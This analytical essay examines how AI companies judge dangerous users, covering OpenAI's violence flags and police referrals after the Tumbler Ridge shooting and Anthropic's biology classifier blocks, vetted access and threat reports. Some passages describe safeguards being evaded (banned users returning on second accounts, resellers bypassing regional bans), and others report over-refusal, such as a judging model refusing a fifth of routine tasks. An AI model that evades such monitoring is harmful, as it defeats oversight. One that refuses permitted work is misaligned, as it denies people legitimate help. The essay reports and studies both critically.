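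The gain also came with more refusals of honest work. With one type of agent software, GPT-5.5 refused 20 per cent of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, compared with about 4 per cent when it was only doing the work. The filter blocked another 40 per cent of the tasks GPT-5.5 was asked to judge. The comparison between refusal rates is rough because the figures may not cover exactly the same runs, but a model that has just been warned about possible danger could plausibly find more of it. Tests of this kind of judge should count the extra false positives as well as the extra catches.

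Even a perfect score here would show only that the agent had found the hazard in the task, because the tasks have no user with a history or a motive. A careless student and a would-be mass murderer could submit the same hazardous task, and the right answer would be to refuse both. No published study appears to have tested how often models or human experts are wrong when they read ordinary users' conversations and guess who is dangerous. The companies' own reviewers make such guesses, but they usually can't check them, for much the same reason that it is hard to prove Prevent works.

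Content is much easier to classify than purpose, because experts can agree on what a text contains and then count a filter's mistakes, whereas purpose may leave no trace in the text. Suppose a philosophy student, a screenwriter working on a villain, and someone who wants humanity to go extinct each send a chatbot the same sentence, "Summarise the best arguments that humanity should go extinct." A filter that sees only that sentence must treat all three people alike, because the inputs are identical.

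More context can sometimes help the company tell them apart, if the student pastes in her reading list or the third person mentions something he has bought. But the company doesn't need to do that for this request, because the arguments are in any library and it can give all three the same summary.

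## How chatbot companies have handled users who write about violence

Chatbot companies have to decide how to respond when a user writes about killing people, though nobody has shown that they can tell which users are dangerous. Most of the public evidence about their responses concerns OpenAI. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user who had written about gun violence and decided not to tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

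### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's automated systems flag conversations for human review, which can lead to a ban and, in a few cases, a referral. These systems include safety classifiers, AI models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and software that compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful material. A reviewer can dismiss a flagged conversation as low risk, find that it broke the rules, or pass it on for a closer look. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth, using structured criteria to judge whether the risk to other people is imminent and credible enough for a referral.

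In most cases where a company acts, it bans the user and does nothing more. A reviewer can usually see from the text whether somebody broke the rules, but has to guess whether that person will hurt anyone. A ban takes the chatbot away from a person who might misuse it, but it also stops the company from seeing what that person writes. If OpenAI bans a dangerous user and tells nobody, it can no longer monitor a danger that perhaps no one else has noticed.

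Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI doesn't describe any way to contest a referral to the police. A user it wrongly suspects may not learn of the referral until officers arrive.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees also discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

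On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in the town of Tumbler Ridge. She then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

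OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, and it gave the police that one too. Its system for catching banned users who come back had missed her.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the original decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see in June 2025. She said it had since made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss a target, a means and a time, and that it would refer the same account today. She also promised a direct contact at the company for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

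The looser criteria might have saved eight lives, but anyone who rereads the account's conversations now knows what its owner did, which must make them look much worse. It also matters how many similar accounts the new criteria would flag. OpenAI should plainly have referred all of them if there were five, but if there were 50,000, the police would have learned very little from a referral.

O'Leary wrote the letter 16 days after the attack, and she says OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". So the company was probably already using looser criteria, at least in part, before the attack, and could have applied them to people it had already banned. She doesn't mention any such review. Reviewing old bans for violence would take fairly little work, because there must be far fewer of them than new conversations to scan.

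Nobody knows what the police would have done with a tip in June 2025. They might have found grounds to act, or spoken to her once and closed the file. British officials closed three Prevent referrals of the Southport attacker before he killed anyone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in April to say he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Canadian officials had already summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned that they might regulate if the company did not change.

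The family of a girl who was seriously hurt has sued OpenAI for negligence. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* reports that a lawsuit over the attack describes ChatGPT as a "trusted confidante, collaborator, and ally". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page on which an American law firm invites the victims' families to get in touch, concentrates on the decision not to call the police. These are separate accusations, because OpenAI could be at fault for not warning the police even if ChatGPT never encouraged the attacker. ChatGPT could also have made her more dangerous without any reviewer having a way to know.

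### Two referrals that led to arrests

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she often went, 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* for the South Korean outlet iNews24. He described a plan to wait for her in a sports facility's car park, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none.

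OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI, which told local investigators, and they arrested him. He lost his job, pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring for two years. The charges included aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, according to 0dev's *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats*.

A case in Brazil is much less clear. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. Police say he discussed killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then killing himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, as Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reported. The ministry passed the information to the state police, who arrested the man three days later, on 19 June. They had prioritised the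 case because they believed he planned to kill the boy by 20 June, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report.

The officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose in his home. The head of the state's cybercrime police said that everything the platform had reported proved true. The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) reports that the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August because of delays in the investigation. By mid-September they had not charged him, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

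*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that his lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The omission could matter a good deal, because the meaning of a message can depend on what it answers. To take an invented example, "Yes, by the 20th" could answer a question about a plan or about a bill. If the lawyer is right, the Brazilian police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers when they decided whether to arrest him.

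### Why an arrest doesn't show that an attack was coming

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and cites news reports of these two cases. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, likewise credits the Brazilian arrest with preventing potential harm.

The Florida referral did find a man who had committed crimes, and it probably spared a woman further stalking, whether or not he would have killed her. The Brazilian evidence is weaker. A noose suggests a plan for suicide more than a plan to kill a child, and investigators were still waiting for test results on what they had seized. The farmer may well have been dangerous, and the arrest may have been right given what the police knew, because officers who hear that a child could die within days can't wait for lab results. But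 the arrest is not evidence of what he would have done otherwise.

The same difficulty applies to any number of arrests. Suppose a company refers 200 people to the police, who arrest 20 of them, and none of the 200 kills anyone. Perhaps the arrests prevented 20 murders, or perhaps none of the 200 would have killed anyone anyway.

OpenAI probably has data for a better test. It has banned users for writing about violence without referring them to police, and the share who later hurt somebody would give a rough idea of what happens after a ban alone. If that share were 1 in 1,000, referring 1,000 similar people could prevent about one attack at most. The banned users would include the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but OpenAI hasn't published how many others it banned without a referral. The study would also have to match banned users to police records, which would seriously intrude on people nobody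 has accused of a crime.

### Over 200 referrals in a quarter

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gives no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also doesn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria have produced many more referrals or only a few more.

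If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are a fair comparison, 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million users, which is very selective. The hypothetical company in the earlier example would have reported about 10,000 harmless people to the police, while OpenAI cannot have wrongly reported more than a few hundred in the quarter. The share of those referrals that involved real threats could still be almost anything. If it were 7.5 per cent, as in that example, 15 of the 200 would be real threats and 185 would be mistakes.

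Such a small number of referrals can't prevent much of the world's violence either. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021. If ChatGPT's weekly users were a tenth as likely to kill as other people, they would still commit more than 1,200 homicides per quarter. Many killings are unplanned, and most killers presumably never mention their plans to a chatbot.

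OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It should contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figure would be how often police who followed up a referral found a real threat. OpenAI may not have that figure, because it depends on the police reporting back.

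Referrals are separate from government requests for user data, in which the authorities approach the company. Stanford CIS (2025) reports that the first known US federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data came to light in October 2025, in a child exploitation investigation. Requests of every kind have since become more common, according to OpenAI's figures for 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* figures for 2026.

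| Type of request | What the authorities want | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-content | Names, email addresses, payment details | 224 | 620 |
| Content | What users typed and what the model answered | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | Data needed to prevent death or serious injury | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests and only one of the ten emergency requests. Separately, it made 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it.

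In three months, OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative more often than governments had asked it for users' conversations in the previous six months. A US judge must find probable cause before issuing a search warrant, but OpenAI's staff need only be worried enough to refer a user to the police.

### Measures that don't involve the police

In October 2026 OpenAI announced several milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. When recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more careful with information people could misuse. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons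 and past mass attacks*.

When the evidence is weak, these responses are much more suitable than a police visit, because a novelist wrongly suspected might only be annoyed for an afternoon. A person in crisis could be more distressed if the chatbot suddenly stopped replying. It's also difficult to predict who will be affected, because OpenAI has not defined the warning signs.

ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. The limit applies to all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, so OpenAI doesn't have to judge their intent. This makes ChatGPT less useful to historians and threat assessors, though they and would-be attackers can find much of the same material elsewhere.

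### Reviewers, other companies and other attackers

All of this depends on staff having time to read users' messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

A backlog is especially harmful when the danger is imminent. The Florida man gave himself until the end of the month, and the Brazilian state police received their tip four days before the date they feared. If a conversation like either of these had waited three weeks in a queue, the referral might have come too late. Looser criteria could lengthen the delays by adding borderline cases to the same queue as urgent ones.

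Other companies face the same choice with little legal direction. US federal law allows but does not require a provider to give the authorities a user's conversations if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving death or serious injury makes this necessary. Each company can therefore set its own threshold, and one might report a message to the police that another would not.

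Michael Varga says in his HSToday article that no framework existed for turning OpenAI's detection of the Tumbler Ridge attacker into a counter-terrorism response. That seems too strong, since OpenAI could have called the police and a dozen of its employees discussed doing so.

Varga lists other attackers who had used chatbots, including the Palm Springs bomber, the Finnish 16-year-old who stabbed three classmates, and a soldier who set off a vehicle bomb in Las Vegas. The man who attacked Windsor Castle in 2021 had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he called Sarai. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reading the chats of the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). He later extended it to the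 murders of two people at the University of South Florida (Daily Citizen, *Florida Expands Criminal Investigation into ChatGPT*).

Varga thinks chatbots speed up radicalisation by agreeing with users and becoming something like a trusted friend. He also sells a product that is supposed to detect this influence. He may be right about some of these people, especially those who spent months talking to a chatbot, but a list of violent chatbot users can't establish that. Some murderers will be among the users of any product that hundreds of millions of people use every week, and those murderers will also have used search engines.

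### People who were not dangerous

There are few well-documented cases of a company mistaking a chatbot user for a violent person. That is weak evidence that mistakes are rare, because a novelist who loses her account has trouble proving why, and a person whom the police visited by mistake has good reason to keep quiet. The Brazilian farmer's case is well known, but nobody can yet say whether it was a mistake.

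The best example of a company wrongly reporting a user involves suspected child abuse rather than threats of violence. In 2022 the journalist Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times how a father in San Francisco had photographed his small son's genital infection for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures as child abuse, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. The pictures alone didn't show that he had taken them for a doctor. A violent message can be just as misleading to a reviewer who doesn't know it is part of a novel.

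Some patients' messages would be especially likely to trigger a filter. People with one common form of obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts about hurting someone they love, often their own child. The thoughts horrify them, and clinicians don't treat such thoughts as a sign of danger. But a parent who describes them to a chatbot may use some of the same words as a parent who is planning a murder. A mistaken police visit could convince the first parent that they really are dangerous. For someone who is suicidal, a visit can be fatal, particularly where officers carry guns.

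Users might also stop confiding in chatbots if they know somebody may be reading. In July 2025, Altman said that conversations with AI should have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist (Smith, 2025). Later that summer, OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers read some conversations and might report users to the police, which made many people furious, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Their anger isn't evidence that anyone changed what they wrote.

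Research on other kinds of surveillance suggests that some people say or read less when they think they are being watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when the public learned how much internet traffic US intelligence agencies were collecting. Those readers were probably curious rather than desperate, so the finding may not apply to people in crisis. Nobody seems to have measured whether distressed users tell chatbots less once they know about referrals. If they do, some will talk to nobody, while others will talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which would be an improvement.

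### Whether companies should have a duty to warn

Altman's comparison with therapists is awkward for OpenAI, because in much of the United States therapists must sometimes break a patient's confidence. The rule comes from a murder in California. In 1969 a Berkeley student told his psychologist he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her.

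Her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that when therapists determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to another person, they must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The court held that a patient's confidentiality gives way when others are in danger.

There is a good case for applying something similar to AI companies. The company may be the only one that knows of a threat, and a telephone call is a very small burden compared with a life. Each company now sets its threshold for making that call in private and can change it without asking anyone. If the law set the standard, legislators could debate it and courts could examine it.

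One civil liberties argument against such a duty is that the company knows too little about its users. OpenAI's reviewers read the words of strangers, without a therapist's chance to meet the person and ask more questions later. Also, if victims could enforce the duty in court, a company would be punished for violence it missed but hardly ever for reporting innocent people. Its lawyers would then advise it to report more people on weaker evidence, and a larger share of those reported would be innocent. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police are a danger to the people they investigate.

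The American constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If a law forced companies to search everybody's conversations for threats, courts might treat the companies as agents of the state, and defendants could then challenge the evidence. Searching for threats is also in some tension with OpenAI's stated plan to encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them. OpenAI has said automated systems would still be able to escalate threats to someone's life to a small team of reviewers. Because people could read fewer conversations, finding threats would depend more on the accuracy of those systems.

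Even for therapists, it is unclear whether the duty saves lives. In a 2014 comparison of US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided the patients most likely to have them, so that fewer dangerous people received treatment. This is one study, and states that passed such laws may have differed from other states in ways it could not fully account for, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

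A narrower duty seems easier to defend. Companies could have to report specific, credible threats against identifiable people, and publish how many reports they make and what came of them. The Florida case would clearly fall under this duty. The California Supreme Court's ruling also concerned a threat to a particular woman, and under the state's later statute, therapists can be liable for failing to protect people only if a patient has threatened a "reasonably identifiable victim". A duty like this would probably not cover the people with the most destructive wishes, because someone who tells a chatbot that all of humanity should die has threatened everyone without identifying a particular victim.

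## Biology blocks and vetted access in practice

A block on a dangerous subject also works against someone who has threatened nobody in particular. Anthropic tried such a block on a large scale in 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and sent almost all biology requests to the weaker Opus 5. Nearly all the users this inconvenienced must have been harmless.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

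Anthropic found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company's classifier could recognise biology but could not yet distinguish harmless biology from dangerous biology well enough. Anthropic released the model with a crude classifier, expecting many false positives, rather than hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. It thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it wanted people in other fields to have the model at once.

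So Anthropic never claimed that most biology questions are dangerous. Biologists bore the cost of an earlier release for everybody else.

In June 2026 an anonymous biologist wrote in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that Fable 5's restrictions blocked questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. The biologist added that a user's past interest in biology could plausibly lead to refusals on every subject, but gave no example.

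Since Anthropic's August update, users should see far fewer switches from Fable 5 to Opus 5 when they ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Written rules and a safety margin

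The classifier learns what to block from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff spent several weeks rewriting it to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. Written rules are much easier for experts to critique than a trained classifier.

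Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it thinks are very likely harmless but are close to the restricted category. A wide margin gives some protection against classifier mistakes and against people who disguise a harmful request as ordinary research, but it blocks more legitimate questions. At launch, the margin covered almost everything in biology.

If the new classifier lets through only harmless material, the 85 per cent cut in switches means at least 85 of every 100 requests blocked at launch were harmless by Anthropic's rules. But the figure doesn't show how many restricted requests now get through. Here is an invented example with a million biology questions, of which 100,000 fall in the restricted category.

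| | At launch | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless questions blocked | 800,500 | 37,500 |
| Restricted questions blocked | 99,500 | 97,500 |
| All blocks | 900,000 | 135,000 |
| Restricted questions missed | 500 | 2,500 |

Blocks fall by 85 per cent, and the share of blocked questions that are restricted rises from 11 to 72 per cent, but the classifier misses five times as many restricted questions. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the classifier lets through 763,000 more harmless questions and 2,000 more restricted ones, nearly all of which honest scientists would have asked. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, so the real increase in misses could be much smaller, or zero.

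### Eleven months without the filter

Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use accidentally switched off the biology blocks for all of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

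After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. Many of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately make harmful requests to test a model.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Red-teaming by contractors | 378 |
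| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 of the others, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual-use content but no clearly concerning misuse.

Finding nobody is weak evidence that the screening works or that such people are very rare. If 1 person in a million wants everyone dead, a random group of 50,000 people has about a 5 per cent chance of including one, so Anthropic should have expected to find nobody whether or not its screening worked. Even a perfect screen that found nobody would rule out only rates above about 1 in 17,000.

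The false alarms are more informative. If each of the 62 transcripts came from a different person, Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged about 0.12 per cent of the contractors. Staff can easily read 62 transcripts, but at a similar rate, the imaginary company in the earlier example had a million users to review.

Anthropic knows whom it asked to red-team Sonnet 5 with harmful requests, so it could estimate how often the model missed such requests from the share of the red-teamers' attempts that it failed to flag. The estimate would be rough, because a paid tester has less reason than a real attacker to be subtle.

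Contractors also differ from the public in that they work for money on assigned tasks and presumably know that the company may read what they write. Few would confide a murderous plan or pursue a private project there, and nobody outside could have known that the filters were off. The vendors had also vetted them, although many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

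Anthropic thinks the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written mainly from a cybersecurity angle, Anthropic's reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) disagrees because someone stuck on a single problem might need only one answer. That is plausible for a trained biologist, but much less so for a beginner who needs help with every step.

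The gap may be more worrying than anything in the transcripts, because a safeguard was off for eleven months and nobody noticed. Anthropic says this makes it more likely that other gaps exist, and it has raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low.

### Thirty-five research efforts

The users behind the worrying biology Anthropic found on its platform were working scientists. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a search of 30 days of activity connected with institutions in states the company regards as adversaries. The search found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

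The report describes five cases in more detail, all involving people who had got round Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries.

| Who used Claude | For what | What the biology classifier did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A platform reselling access to dozens of life scientists | A grant application for work that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked the requests |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Planning research on a virus with pandemic potential | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
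| One customer of another reseller | A complete grant application about how viruses escape the immune system | Let Opus 5 draft it, in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Software for designing molecules related to toxins, with a medical goal | Let most of it through |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins on a computer, mostly with medical aims | Let most of it through |

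Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. It still banned the accounts, and in the two toxin cases it cited the regional rule, which it can enforce without judging anyone's intent.

Some details do look suspicious. In the first grant application, civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military research institute. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports. A researcher might do that to hide a weapons programme, but also to protect a patent or follow a confidentiality rule.

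Suspicion can also grow as other people repeat it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientific researchers had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had written that the work *could* support such development. If a scientist had been named, that change in wording could have ended their career, or worse.

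Screening users by intent can miss people who don't know they are working on weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If they had used a chatbot, even a perfect check of their intent would have cleared them, as it would have cleared the Aum members who unknowingly worked on the group's weapons.

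The bans had limited effect. The first platform was back within days and later sent the requests Claude would refuse to a more permissive competitor. The classifier did better in the second case, where Anthropic judges that its weakest models gave mostly clerical help. The toxin cases fell outside the classifier's intended scope, because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these users were experts working on new molecules.

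Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so no classifier can both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic had been planning a form of vetted access since October 2024, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to judge partners on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

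OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research works similarly, requiring a verifiable affiliation, a suitable research purpose and employer supervision. OpenAI also reserves GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for life science research, for vetted customers.

These rules suit large drug companies and universities, which have a legal department to sign the terms, a safety officer to name as the responsible person, and a public record of research. An independent researcher may have none of these. A student might get access through a supervisor, but only if the university has joined and the supervisor agrees. Scientists in poorer countries may work at genuine institutions with little online presence and no compliance staff, and a company in California will find them harder to check.

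Price is a separate obstacle, and companies can remove it more easily. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world. But if a virologist has a free subscription without vetted access, Fable 5 will still pass their virology questions to Opus 5. Neither a subscription nor good credentials will help scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

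Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic says safe access will require keeping data long enough to notice misuse, and it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers had arranged for it to keep none. A drug company with an unpatented molecule has an honest reason to want that. Some of the researchers in the threat report had an honest reason too, and apparently wanted to hide their work from Anthropic.

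Vetting does not guarantee good behaviour either. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included a version of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology blocks. Anthropic checked the logs and thinks the risk was low. thezvi suspects that, if anything, the contractors were collecting answers to train another model, which would be a commercial motive.

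### How DNA suppliers check their customers

Companies that make DNA to order have faced the same problem for much longer. Scientists send them a genetic sequence and receive the physical molecule. Several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to check the sequence and the customer. The US government issued similar guidance in 2010.

The supplier compares the ordered sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and confirms who the customer is. If the sequence raises concern, staff ask what it is for and check that the customer's institution does that sort of work. They can refuse the order and contact the authorities. Most orders raise no concern, so staff ask intrusive questions only of people who want something sensitive.

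An AI company could partly copy this by asking for credentials only when a user wants help with restricted work. But a DNA supplier has the advantage that it ships a physical product to an address, can take a few days over a difficult order, and can phone the customer's safety officer. Chatbot users expect an answer in seconds and may not know what they will ask next.

Even with those advantages, the checks can fail badly. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had sent 38 suppliers orders that screening should have stopped, and 36 filled them. The test did not measure how often suppliers turn away honest customers, presumably most often small, unknown laboratories.

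### The anthrax letters

Vetted access relies partly on the idea that people with good credentials have good intentions. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, are hard to reconcile with that idea.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for two decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He would have passed almost any vetting. He was an expert on anthrax vaccines, he helped the FBI examine evidence in the case, and in 2003 he received one of the Defense Department's highest civilian awards. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

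Not everyone accepts this conclusion. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, though the genetic evidence was consistent with a flask in Ivins's keeping. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found weaknesses in how the FBI validated its genetic tests and in its statistics. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the material unnoticed. But the FBI also relied on other evidence, including his unexplained late nights in the laboratory, and neither review set out to decide whether he was guilty.

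If the FBI was right, the most dangerous person in the building had an excellent record, and the Army learned nothing useful from it. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who studied his medical records for a federal court reported in 2011 that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. The people who cleared him had not obtained or acted on that information. AI companies are even less likely to see a customer's psychiatric records, and most scientists would strongly object if companies could.

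Suspicion also harmed an innocent man in this case. Before turning to Ivins, investigators spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". In 2008 the government agreed to a settlement with Hatfill worth about $5.8 million.

The anthrax letters are still a poor model for omnicide. The FBI believed Ivins wanted to revive support for his vaccine research, which depended on the public being alive and afraid. One case also doesn't show how common people like him are among thousands of biodefence scientists.

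### Small numbers do most of the work

Vetted access could reduce risk even if credentials were no guide to intent, because it lets in far fewer people. The following example uses invented figures and assumes that 1 person in a million wants everyone dead, whatever their training. It compares the groups by multiplying the expected number of such people in each group by how much more likely they would be to succeed than an ordinary user.

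| Group given full access | People | Expected number who want everyone dead | Relative chance of success | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Vetted scientists | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Students and independent researchers | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

The scientists are each a thousand times more likely to succeed than a member of the public, but as a group they pose only a tenth of the public's risk. If they were ten thousand times more likely to succeed, the two groups would pose equal risk. Judging by Sandberg and Nelson's risk-chain model, a gap that large is possible when a task has many hard steps.

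On these figures, letting in the students and independent researchers would add only 1 per cent to the risk from the scientists. The better reason to exclude them is that their credentials are easier to fake. Anyone can claim to be an independent researcher, so a programme that did not check would gradually become open to the public. Partial solutions include references from established scientists and access through a supervised university account, but each would take staff time and bring in little money.

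### The case against the blocks

The anonymous biologist was frustrated by the launch, but mainly argues that nearly all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict AI in biology has to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The US government once treated cryptography as a munition, and few people now think that was wise. The biologist also warns that Anthropic, by describing its own product as a biological danger, may provoke governments into rules that slow research everywhere. The essay appeared shortly after the government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and the biologist thought Anthropic's rhetoric was partly to blame for the order.

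Anthropic would presumably point to its capability tests. The biologist objects that outsiders can't inspect those tests, and instead examines BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis that people can apply to see. One question is which human organ the data came from, though the genes are apparently from a mouse. The biologist lists several other apparent errors and acknowledges that some of these criticisms may be mistaken. The criticisms are a reason for outside experts to examine the secret tests, but they are fairly weak evidence about whether Fable 5 would help a poisoner.

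The essay's scientific argument is that progress in biology is limited by slow experiments with living things, which no amount of reasoning can replace. If so, an attacker with a brilliant chatbot would still get stuck on the laboratory work, as most of the beginners in the Active Site trial did. But slow experiments would also limit what AI can do for medicine, so blocking it couldn't hold back cures very much. Yet the essay says that AI models could help save millions of lives. AI could help medicine a lot and attackers only a little if medical researchers have laboratories and attackers don't, which is a better argument than the one the essay makes.

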